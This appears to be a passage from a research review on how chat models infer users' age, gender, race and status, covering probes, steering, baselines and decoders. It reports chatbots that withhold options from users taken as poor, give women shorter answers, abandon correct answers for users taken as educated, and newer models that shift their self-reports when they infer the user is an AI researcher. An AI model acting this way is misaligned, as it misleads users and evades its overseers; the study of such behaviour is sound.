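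Together with the likelihood results, these failures suggest that a model can recognise a style without being able to produce it. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used different models. Most of the imitators were chat assistants, whose later training may have made it harder for them to leave their usual style, as Milička and colleagues found for registers. A direct test would measure both abilities in the same model, before and after that training.

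Steering can change a model's style without relying on how it responds to instructions. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite a sample of a person's writing to reverse one aspect at a time, such as its tone or use of figurative language. For each aspect, they subtracted the average activation for the rewrites from the activation for text in the person's style. They then steered the model with a combination of four of these directions while it rewrote another text.

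On Reddit posts, texts from the steered Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.656 for LUAR similarity to the target writer's own texts. Simply asking the model to imitate the writer gave a score of 0.849, but mostly because the model copied the writing sample. Its overlap with the sample was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for steering. With prompts that first described the writer's style, the model copied much less and scored up to 0.654, almost as high as with steering. Steering had a clearer advantage on two other measures of style.

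The directions for different aspects shared a large component, which Tran and colleagues call a "shared authorship backbone". Steering with this component alone matched the target's style less closely than adding the differences between aspects. But every direction contrasts the person's style with rewrites by a language model, so the shared component may partly represent the difference between that model's writing and anyone else's, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge.

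## A dashboard that reads and edits a chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot often has no samples of its user's earlier writing, but the conversation contains cues to the user's age or schooling. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for such attributes in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat assistant with 13 billion parameters. They call the information about the user encoded in these activations the chatbot's *user model*. They also built TalkTuner, an interface that shows people what the probes detect and lets them change it. Several later experiments reuse their conversations or probes.

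### Role-played users

Chen and colleagues generated between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with assigned attributes. They divided age into child, adolescent, adult and older adult; education into some schooling, high school, and college or beyond; and socioeconomic status into lower, middle and upper. Gender had two categories, as the researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

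To read a user's age, the researchers added the start of a reply, "I think the age of this user is", to the end of the conversation. For the other attributes, they replaced the word "age". They then trained linear probes, which they call *reading probes*, on the activation at the last token of this unfinished sentence. The next word should be the user's age, so the sentence prompts the model to gather whatever it has extracted about age at that position.

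On conversations not used for training, the reading probes had an accuracy of 0.98 for age, 0.97 for socioeconomic status, 0.96 for education and 0.94 for gender. Accuracy rose from early layers to later ones. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model works out the attributes as it processes the conversation, rather than merely passing on revealing words.

### Control probes and the flights to Hawaii

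The most accurate probes were not the best for steering, so Chen and colleagues trained a separate set, the *control probes*. They trained these on the activation at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. The control probes were slightly less accurate, at 0.91 to 0.96, but steering with their weights changed the chatbot's answers more reliably.

The position probably matters because the model is about to write something different at each one. After "I think the age of this user is", the activation has to make a word such as "adult" probable, so a probe trained there may learn a direction that partly represents this word. At the end of a request for holiday advice, the model is about to give the advice, so a direction learned there is more likely to affect what the advice contains.

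To steer the model, the researchers added eight times a probe's weight vector to the activations at layers 20 to 29 of 40. They tested 30 questions per attribute, and GPT-4 judged whether the steering had the intended effect. Across attributes, the success rate ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 for the control probes and from 0.80 to 0.93 for the reading probes. The control probes therefore succeeded on 28 to 30 of the 30 questions and the reading probes on 24 to 28, a difference of a few questions per attribute.

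When asked about transport to Hawaii, the unsteered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers steered its picture of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. A person on a tight budget might want the cheaper flights listed first, but this answer withheld the direct flights, and nothing in the conversation would have alerted the user.

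As the researchers steered the chatbot's picture of its user more strongly towards upper class, the chatbot recommended more expensive apartments in New York and more expensive cars.

### The interface and its first 19 users

TalkTuner places a panel beside a chat window. After each turn, it runs the reading probes and displays a confidence score for each attribute. The user can correct a wrong reading, or try a different one, by pressing a button that steers the model with the control probes. The user can then regenerate the last answer and compare the two versions. In one demonstration, switching the gender to male and regenerating an answer about clothes produced more masculine suggestions.

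Chen and colleagues tested the interface with 19 people. The probes became more accurate as the conversations went on, reaching an average accuracy of 78% across age, gender and education after six turns. Accuracy was higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns.

Nineteen people are too few to settle whether the probes work worse for women in general. The 78% is also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate giving everyone the same answer would be. In a group of graduate students, for example, always answering "adult" and "college or beyond" would be right about both age and education. A better test would include enough children, retired people and people who left school early to compare the groups.

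The participants' reactions were mostly favourable. According to the project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, eight people were surprised that the chatbot had a user model or that the model was so accurate, and seven said that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it again. But some participants trusted the chatbot less after they used the controls to compare answers and found that it gave women shorter and less detailed ones. One participant said that it might be uncomfortable for a poor person to set their own status to "low".

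Later work suggests that the probes may misread women partly because they classify neutral text as male. *What gives you away*, a 2026 forum post, describes retraining the probes for four newer models. On one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, the gender probe gave a neutral question a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. The phrase "As a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, while "As a mum of three" lowered it only to about 0.50.

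The two phrases shifted the total that goes into the probe's sigmoid function by the same amount, about 2.75. The father's phrase raised it to 5.5 and the mother's lowered it to 0, because the neutral question already had a total of about 2.75, well on the male side. Sigmoid(0) is 0.5, so a dashboard would show a woman who has just mentioned being a mother as equally likely to be a man or a woman.

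"My husband and I" also shifted the probe's estimate slightly in the wrong direction, with a probability of 0.97 that the user was male. The difference is small and comes from a single phrase, but it may mean that the probe responds partly to male words even when they refer to someone other than the user.

### The follow-up on several models

*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to several open-weight chatbots. Linear probes could again identify the role-played users' attributes in the residual stream, so the result was not specific to Llama-2.

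The researchers also changed the user's attributes in the input and measured how the probe's reading changed. Then they steered the activations and measured how the answers changed, this time with 120 requests. They report that steering had the same effect on the answers as stating the user's attribute in the prompt. The first study did not make this comparison, so its steered answers might have differed from anything the chatbot would write for a real user of that kind.

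To see which words a reading depended on, they deleted words from the user's messages one at a time and ran the probe again.

The researchers still trained the probes on role-played conversations, but also tested them on comments by real Reddit users who had stated their gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time without further training. In a similar test in the first study, the reading probes scored 0.85 and the control probes 0.70. The drop for the control probes is a reason for caution about using them outside role-play, since the dashboard uses them for steering.

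Chen and colleagues conclude that the user model is "a basic mechanism of implicit social cognition". For that to be true, the activations would have to contain an estimate of the user and not only a record of revealing words, and accurate probes alone don't establish this.

### What a word count recovers

In October 2026, Garg used these role-played conversations to compare word counts with published probes. He trained classifiers on single words, pairs of words and sequences of two to four characters. Simple linear classifiers worked best. The table compares their accuracy with that of the probes. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the share of the most common category, which is the accuracy of always guessing that category.

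| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Word baseline | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.33 |

Every reading probe scores within the baseline's interval, and every control probe scores below the baseline. A classifier that used only the user's turns did about as well, at 0.91 to 0.98, so the cues are in what the role-played user writes.

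Many of these cues probably come from stereotypes, as they may for other invented authors. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, another forum post, describes training age probes for Llama-3.2-3B on some of the same conversations. The message "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" consistently activated the direction for a child, and a question about fun things to do in retirement activated the one for an older adult. A list of keywords such as "candy" and "retirement" would classify both messages correctly.

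Garg also gives each probe a normalized score, the share of headroom, with the word baseline as the floor. Nobody knows the best accuracy that a perfect reader could reach on these conversations, so he sets the ceiling to 1. For gender, the score is

(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

or 0.27 with the unrounded figures. The reading probe thus closed about a quarter of the gap between the word baseline and perfect accuracy.

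This figure of a quarter is imprecise. Garg tested each attribute on a fifth of its conversations, or 580 to 900, so a difference of 0.02 amounts to 12 to 18 conversations. The score would be 0.45 if the true baseline were 0.89, the lower end of its interval, and zero if it were 0.94, the upper end. For education the score is −0.24 because the probe did slightly worse than the word count. Garg therefore relies here on the direct comparison between probe and baseline, and treats the normalized scores mainly as a sign of how little room there is to improve on the baseline.

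The baseline did worse when its training and test conversations were written by different models. It scored 0.76 for gender, 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status when trained on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations. The released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the conversation.

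For gender, though, a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations also scored only 0.77. Llama-2-Chat's role-played men and women therefore seem harder to tell apart by their words, which would explain most of the fall from 0.92 to 0.76. For age and socioeconomic status, the scores within Llama-2-Chat conversations were 0.93 and 0.97, so changing the generator lowered the scores by five and seven points.

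A probe that clearly beat the weaker baseline of 0.77 for gender on the Llama-2-Chat conversations would be better evidence of a user model than a score of 0.94 on a mixture of both sources. Garg made a similar comparison when he reexamined probes that detect whether a statement is true. After training on statements that compare two numbers, a word-based classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, which is about chance, while the probes scored 0.97. Wording that gives away the answer in one collection doesn't help in the other, so the probes must have relied on something more general.

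For users, the nearest equivalent is the Reddit test, which applied probes trained on role-played conversations to comments by real people. Garg's analysis doesn't cover this test. A word-based classifier trained on the same conversations might score much lower on the Reddit comments than the probes' 89.5%, which would be good evidence that the activations contain more than the words the classifier uses. But if the comments mention boyfriends and beards, the classifier could do well too.

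Since the scores on role-played conversations do not settle whether the chatbot has a user model, Garg suggests testing on conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away. These conversations must still contain some cue to the attribute, but it could be one that a word-count classifier could not have learned from the training conversations. Conversations with real users come closer to this, because those users have not been told to play someone of a particular age.

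### Rising accuracy across layers

Probe accuracy rises from layer to layer, which seems at first to count against Garg's criticism. The words are there from the beginning, so if they alone were enough, a probe on an early layer should do as well as one on a late layer.

But the reading probes use only the last token of the added sentence. That token is the word "is" in every conversation, so a probe reading it before the first layer could only guess. Accuracy has to rise once attention brings in information from the user's messages, even if that information is only a weighted count of words such as "dinosaurs" and "retirement".

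*What gives you away* traces this movement. Its author changed one feature of a message at a time, such as adding an emoji, and swapped activations between the two versions to locate the difference. In the early layers, the difference was concentrated around the edited words. It typically reached the last token around layer 16 of 28 for emojis and explicit statements about the user, and around layer 6 for contractions and other marks of formality. A probe on the last token would therefore improve with depth simply because the cues arrive there at different layers.

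Averaging the activations over all tokens would avoid this problem, because the probe would then have access to every word even at the earliest layers. Lauscher and colleagues did this when they probed for age and gender, and found only small differences between layers. They used other models and real writers, so their result does not show what happens in Llama-2-Chat, but it gives little support to the idea that demographic information builds up steadily with depth.

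An accurate probe reading at the added sentence shows what the model can infer about the user's age when prompted for it. The control probes work without that sentence, so they are better evidence about ordinary conversations. Even an accurate reading does not mean that the model can report the attribute. In *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, the age probes were highly accurate, yet Llama-3.2-3B mostly answered "child" when asked directly for the user's age group.

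The same post describes conversations in which one user takes over from another without warning. In one, questions about a teddy bear are followed by a request for a memo about project deadlines. The probe's reading changed to the new age group within two turns on average. The chatbot may have been updating its estimate of the user, but a probe that only tracked the topic would show the same change.

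### Steering against the criticism

Steering is harder to dismiss, because Garg's baseline concerns only what a probe can read. Adding a control probe's direction changes the chatbot's answers, which a word count does not do, so the model's later layers respond to that direction.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Role-played poor users presumably talk about tight budgets and rich ones about luxury, so a probe for socioeconomic status may learn a direction for cheapness. Adding that direction would make the chatbot recommend cheaper apartments without any estimate of the user's status. Similarly, a direction for childhood might just represent simple language. Either effect would count as a success under GPT-4's grading. The follow-up's comparison with stated attributes doesn't fully separate an estimate of the user's status from a direction for cheapness, since a user who mentions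 a low income also makes cheap options more relevant.

An experiment with arithmetic is less open to this objection. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a forum post from 2026, reused the education direction on Llama-2-Chat-13B. In each conversation, the chatbot had correctly solved a school maths problem, and the user called the answer wrong and gave another number. The author steered the model's picture of the user towards college-educated, in the opposite direction, or by the same amount in a random direction, and counted how often the chatbot adopted the user's number across 1,000 problems. In a smaller follow-up, the chatbot was wrong and the user was right.

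| Steering | Adopted a wrong correction | Adopted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards a college-educated user | 97% | 99.5% |
| Away from a college-educated user | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction | No change | 85% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the change. The arithmetic was also the same throughout, and there is no obvious reason why a direction that represented only academic subjects or long words would affect whether the chatbot accepted a correction. Without steering, the chatbot accepted right corrections 24 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Steering towards an educated user reduced this difference to 2.5 points, so the chatbot accepted corrections almost regardless of whether they were right.

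That could reflect a representation of how much the user knows, or one of how authoritative the user's message sounds, which need not involve education. The experiment covers one task and a model from 2023.

None of these steering experiments shows that an ordinary cue in a message affects the answer through the probe's direction. Testing that requires leaving the cue in place and cancelling its effect on the activations. *What gives you away* includes one such case, in which a user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The gender probe gave a probability of 0.88 that the user was male. Adding an emoji changed the reading to 0.90 for female, and the answer dwelt more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards male, the emphasis on anxiety disappeared. However, the steering raised the probability of male to 0.998,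 far above the original 0.88, so it may have suppressed more than the emoji had added.

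## Stated, stereotyped and naturally inferred users

A user can tell a chatbot that she is 70, hint at her age by mentioning her bowls club and grandchildren, or ask about a broken boiler and reveal her age only through her choice of words. The role-played conversations behind TalkTuner mix the first two kinds of cue, so they cannot show whether a model treats them alike or what it infers about people who offer neither.

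### Accuracy and fidelity

Suppose a man asks for tips on clothing design and the model infers that he is a woman. A probe that outputs "female" matches the model's inference, even though it is wrong about the man. Training a probe on users' true attributes rewards *accuracy* about the user, so measuring its *fidelity* to the model's inference requires separate evidence of what the model inferred.

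"Belief" here means a model's tendency to answer as though the user had some attribute. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls it a *revealed belief* when it shows in the model's answers. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the chatbot suggests an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

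### Stated attributes after six rounds

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses 14,000 conversations built from templates to separate statements from stereotypes. Each conversation opens with an introduction that either states one attribute ("Hello, I'm a grandmother") or gives no information. In each of the next six rounds, the simulated user mentions a food, drink, hobby or character trait and asks for advice, and the model replies. Some items are neutral, such as bread, and 404 are stereotypes, such as miso soup for Asian users. The researchers collected most of the stereotypes from social science articles. The conversations cover 13 groups across age, gender, race and socioeconomic status.

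The researchers ran the conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and used four tests:

- **Probe.** As in TalkTuner, they added "I think the gender of this user is" (or another attribute) and applied a linear probe. They had trained the probe on introductions alone, with an extra category for "no information".
- **Surprisal.** After the same words, they checked which group's name had the lowest surprisal, that is, the highest probability.
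- **Direct question.** The user asks, for example, "What is my gender?"
- **Indirect questions.** The user asks for something that depends on the attribute, such as a social media bio with pronouns. A program then searches the answer for the names of groups.

The table shows how often each test still gave the stated gender after six rounds on neutral topics.

| Model | Probe | Lowest surprisal | Direct question | Indirect questions |
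|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.4% | 69.3% | 14.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.3% | 77.2% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44.1% | 90.4% | 4.3% | 43.8% |

The probe failed to detect the user's gender in more than half of OLMo's conversations, but the right gender still had the lowest surprisal in 90% of them, so the information was there. The probe was trained on single greetings and may work less well after a long exchange. Scores on questions were low mostly because of answers that named no group, including refusals. When users had stated their age, for instance, only 0.4% of Gemma's indirect answers named a single wrong age group.

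### Stereotypes without a statement

The probes' training data contained no hobbies or foods, so any link between miso soup and Asian users in their predictions has to come from the language model. This is an advantage over TalkTuner's probes.

When users did not state their identity, six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics led the probe to classify 98.8% of Gemma's users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama the figures were 24.6% and zero, and for OLMo the probe never chose "Asian". When asked indirect questions, however, Llama named an Asian identity in 25.8% of its answers, compared with 2.1% after neutral topics, while Gemma did so in only 0.2%. A strong probe reading therefore may not show up in the model's answers. When asked directly at the end of the conversation, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2.4% of its answers.

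Some of these answers may continue the topic without any inference about the user. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from their culture, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. The conversation had already covered Asian food and hobbies for several rounds, so these were natural subjects for any user.

The probes also correctly gave "no information" right after an uninformative greeting. But after six rounds about things like bread, water and watching films, they classified all of Gemma's users and 90% of Llama's as children. Nothing in those topics suggests a child, so readings from long conversations need a neutral comparison like the one Neplenbroek and colleagues used.

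### Stereotypes against a statement

In over half of the 14,000 conversations, the topics contradicted the introduction. The table shows how often two of the tests gave "male" for users who had introduced themselves as men.

| Model | Probe, neutral topics | Probe, "female" topics | Surprisal, neutral topics | Surprisal, "female" topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 55.8% | 99.6% | 51.2% |
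| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8% | 60.6% | 65.2% | 31.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 81.2% | 42.2% | 99.6% | 85.6% |

For Llama, "female" now had the lowest surprisal in 69% of conversations with men who had stated their gender. Stereotypes overrode stated race less often in Llama. It inferred the stated race in nearly every conversation with Black users, for example, but it identified white users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian slightly more often than as white. In Gemma, stereotypes also overrode many statements of race.

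A person would not normally reject a man's stated gender because he was interested in clothing design. One explanation for the probes' shift is that the models add up cues and give a stated gender little more weight than a hobby. Another is that the models retain the stated gender, but "clothing design" separately makes words such as "woman" more probable. The answers fit the second explanation slightly better, because they changed much less than the probes did. Gemma's indirect answers referred to these men as female 8.6% of the time and Llama's 3.4%, and neither model did so when asked directly.

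Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering them with the probe's weights for the user's stated group during the test questions. With steering, "male" had the lowest surprisal in every conversation for the men in the table, in all three models. The share of Gemma's indirect answers that referred to these men only as male rose from 46% to 81%. Steering worked less well for non-binary users of Llama, whose stated gender had the lowest surprisal in only about 54% of conversations.

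This correction requires knowing the user's identity, which the user had stated. When the user had stated nothing, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead, and this mostly failed. Llama's references to a Hispanic identity after stereotypically Hispanic topics even rose from 34% to 42%. Very strong steering also made the text incoherent. At the highest strength towards "male", a story about a man's hobby ended up repeating "son tells him" over and over. The introductions used to train the probe included "a son", so the probe's direction may partly represent such words.

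### Distilling a model's beliefs

Templates give researchers control, but few people talk in them. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts from a safety dataset. Nobody had labelled the users, so the researchers took the model's own answers as the labels. They worked with three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and left the models' parameters unchanged:

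1. They give the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as gender, income and trust in AI. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the resulting probabilities. These averages are the target.
2. They run the model on the conversation without the questions and take the activation h at the last token. A matrix A compresses its 4,096 numbers to 128: v = Ah.
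3. They give a second copy of the model one of the questions but not the conversation. A matrix B expands v to 4,096 numbers, which they add to the copy's activation: h' = h_copy + Bv.
4. They adjust A and B until the copy's answers come close to the target.

Everything the copy has to go on about the user must therefore pass through the 128 numbers in v. The loss for one question is

loss = Σ p ln(p/q)

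where p is the target probability of an option and q is the copy's. If the target is 80% female and 20% male, a copy that gives each 50% has a loss of 0.19, and a copy that gives 75% and 25% has a loss of 0.007.

Linear probes on Llama's 128 numbers recovered the model's top answers with an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full activation and 0.32 for random vectors. These scores measure only how well the probes recover the model's answers, so they could be high even if the model were wrong about every user.

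To test steering, Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average v for one value of an attribute, such as "male", from the average for another, such as "female". They added the result to the model's activations through B and counted how many multiple-choice answers changed to the new value. They compared this with two other ways of steering, one using the difference between raw activations and the other using a random vector of the same size.

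| Model | 128-number vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison is biased towards the new method, because B was trained to change answers to these very questions and the raw directions were not. In a few examples beyond multiple choice, steering also changed the hero of a story or a film recommendation. Holmov and colleagues found that a model's inference about a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request.

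The steering was not very selective. In Llama, changing one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve. The model may link some attributes, such as education and income, in which case changing one should affect the other. But the directions for four attributes, including trust in AI and tolerance of its errors, were nearly parallel, so the method can hardly separate them.

### From stated cues to ordinary conversations

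Holmov and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on users' statements about themselves works when the user makes no such statement. They put sentences such as "I don't have much money" in front of 100 unrelated tasks and trained probes on the activations. They tested these probes on the collected conversations, and also did the reverse, training on the conversations and testing on the statements. The table gives F1 scores, with chance at about 0.34. "Stated to natural" means trained on statements and tested on conversations.

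| Model | Stated to stated | Stated to natural | Natural to stated | Natural to natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A probe can therefore be almost perfect on stated attributes and close to useless in conversation, partly because the test on stated attributes was easy. Each value had only four fixed phrasings, and the test set reused them with new tasks, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognising a few sentences.

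The near-chance scores also make the failure look somewhat worse than it is. The probes trained on statements had an AUROC of about 0.66 on the conversations, where guessing gives 0.5. As with the medical probes, some of the drop in F1 may come from cutoffs that no longer fit. But probes trained on the conversations scored 0.91 to 0.92, so better cutoffs would not close the gap. The labels in one test were also the attributes in the statements, while those in the other were the model's multiple-choice answers.

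Holmov and colleagues present this as a test of the approach in *Reading Between the Prompts*, but they did not use the original probes. Those probes were trained on a wider range of introductions and did respond to stereotypes that the user never connected to any group. It is unclear how well those probes would work on real conversations.

### The default user and similarity across models

The user vectors for different conversations were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to their mean (1 means the same direction). Probes applied to this mean predicted a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, but only the prediction of good intentions had high confidence. Holmov and colleagues attribute the default to the conversations they used.

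Other tests suggest a different default for the same model. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, "female" always had the lowest surprisal for Llama 3.1 8B. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. So the identity a model assigns to its user may depend heavily on how researchers ask. With a default this strong, a single answer is weak evidence of what the model has inferred from the conversation.

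The three models had similar user vectors once Holmov and colleagues subtracted each model's mean. Pairs of models scored 0.73 to 0.79 on a measure of whether they place the same conversations close together, where 1 is a perfect match and shuffled conversations scored 0.01. The researchers also rotated one model's vectors to fit another's. When the two models had inferred different things about a user, the second model's probe, applied to the rotated vector, gave the first model's inference 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

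This similarity may not be specific to users. All three models processed the same texts, and any representation of topic would also place two conversations about cooking close together. Comparing the user vectors with vectors for topic alone would help to separate similarity between users from similarity between topics.

### Decoders that answer in words

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can find only the attributes they thought to ask about. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, instead trained a decoder that answers questions about a user in ordinary language. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the underlying method, which trains a copy of the model to answer questions about the original's activations.

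To train the decoder, Choi and colleagues put an attribute in the system prompt, for example that the user exercises a few times a month. The user then asked a question to which the attribute was relevant, such as how many calories to eat. The researchers kept only the examples in which the model's answer reflected the attribute. They inserted the activations from the user's question into the decoder, asked it about the user, and trained it to give the answer that matched the attribute. They left out the activations from the system prompt so that the decoder could not read the attribute directly from them.

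They tested the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B on real conversations from PRISM. To find the model's revealed belief about a user's gender, they had the model write a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary for the user, and kept only the conversations in which both implied the same gender. The decoder matched the user's true gender in 61% of these conversations, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief in 73%, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true genders did. So a probe trained on true labels can be a poor measure of what the model has inferred.

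Asking worked worse with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The model gave the true gender 26% of the time in free-form answers and 6% in multiple choice, while the decoder reached 47%, which is still low for an attribute with two common values. A tendency to avoid naming a gender may explain some of the low scores for asking, but it isn't the only obstacle. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* had Llama-3.2-3B report the user's age group with a random code word, and accuracy was still low. Steering the activations towards the right age group raised accuracy.

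Because the decoder is a language model that receives activations from the user's whole message, it might reconstruct the message and make its own guess about the user. An experiment by Choi and colleagues makes this less likely. They found small sets of neurons that influenced which country the model assigned to the user, including a set of 14 for France. Activating the France neurons shifted the model's answers towards France without any change to the message, and the decoder's answers shifted too, although it had not been trained on such changes.

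A decoder that reads user attributes accurately may still be poor for steering the model. Versions that received activations from one middle layer or from all layers read attributes about equally well. But when the researchers adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a new answer, the model's own behaviour reliably changed to match that answer only with the all-layer version. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, later recovered user attributes with a decoder that works only from a short list of concepts.

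### Six cues for one identity

If models represent stated and natural cues differently, their answers should depend on which cue they receive. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models six cues to the same identities. Four of the cues were a typical name or an explicit statement, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were earlier chats, one by a real person and one by a language model playing a person. Each of the ten personas specified only an age, a gender or a race. The 1,666 questions covered medical, legal and salary advice, medical claims, personal conflicts and political writing.

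In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered a health question with "yes" when it had no information about the user. It still answered "yes" after earlier chats by men, women or non-binary people. When the user stated their gender, it answered "no" for all three genders.

Answers averaged over repeated responses were highly correlated across cues, at 0.91 to 0.96. Much of this correlation probably comes from the questions, since a surgeon's recommended salary will be higher than a cashier's under any cue. Weeber and colleagues therefore also tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in 20 when users stated the attribute themselves, in nine when the cue was real people's earlier chats, and in one when it was a name in the system prompt.

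Which groups differed also depended on the cue. The differences found with real chats exactly matched those from at least one other cue in only two of nine cases. Salary recommendations were up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age. On personal conflicts and political writing, the differences between Black and white personas tended to be in opposite directions for chats and statements.

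Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated attribute as a request to take it into account, and that they do not connect a person's chats or name to the same internal representation. The study measured only the models' answers, but the poor transfer between probes fits this explanation.

The evidence for the nine differences found with real chats is weaker than it looks. Each persona had only five earlier chats, whose subjects the researchers did not control, and the statistical test treated the many responses that followed as independent observations. If two of one group's five chats happened to be about illness, that alone could change the medical advice.

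The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that some newer models report less confidence about their own behaviour when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher.

These results also bear on the follow-up to TalkTuner, in which steering changed a chatbot's answers as much as stating the attribute did. If stating an attribute has an unusually strong effect, steering of that strength may exaggerate how much answers change for users who never mention their age or gender.

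## Tracing and removing the effect of demographic cues

Steering the chatbot behind TalkTuner changed its answers, but ordinary cues may not work through the same signal. Researchers trace the effect of a cue, such as a mention of grandchildren, by comparing runs of the model with and without it. They then copy the difference into another run, or remove it, and check whether the answer changes.

### Copying activations between runs

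Kulumba and colleagues applied this copying technique, called *activation patching*, to authorship encoders. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one layer's activations with the saved ones. If "Paris" becomes more probable, the copied activations carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows where copying has an effect.

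Copying activations from a run with a demographic cue into a neutral run tests whether those activations are sufficient to produce the cue's effect. Copying neutral activations into the cued run tests whether the cued activations are necessary. Activations may be sufficient without being necessary, because other components sometimes take over when a researcher disrupts the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a result applies only to the kind of prompts tested.

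Van Koevering and Field patched activations between 1,034 pairs of requests that differed in gender-associated wording. The output changed most when they patched layers 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 of 28, close to the layer where their probe did best. But they measured how far the output moved from the original, not whether it moved towards the output for the other wording, so a patch that merely disrupted the model would also score highly. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results can depend on the choice of measure and on how researchers alter the prompt.

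### Matched dialogues about films

Yan, Wu and Le (2026) connected cues, activations and answers in one experiment in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of dialogues in which the user never states an identity but gives one cue per turn, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or a question about playground games. The cues pointed to one of nine groups: Black, Asian or white; male or female; child, adolescent, adult or older adult. Each set also had a neutral version on the same general topics. Every dialogue ended with a request for five films. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4.

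They measured the change in recommendations in two ways:

- **Plot distance.** A separate model converts the plot summaries of the five films into a vector. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors for the cued and neutral lists.
- **Associated films.** GPT-4o labels each film according to whether it is culturally associated with the group. If three of the five films have the label after the cues and one has it after the neutral dialogue, the change is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

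One of the researchers labelled 90 films without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 93% of them for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

To find the layers that mattered, Yan and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of the cued dialogue into the neutral run. Leaving out a small constant, they scored each layer as

recovery = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

where D measures the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities. If the cued and neutral runs differ by 0.20 and patching reduces the difference to 0.05, the recovery is 0.75. They kept the ten layers with the highest average. Layers near the output have an advantage here, because little computation remains after the patch to bring the neutral dialogue back in.

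At these layers, they measured the size of the internal difference:

size = ‖h_cued − h_neutral‖ / ‖h_request‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, and h_request is the activation for the film request alone.

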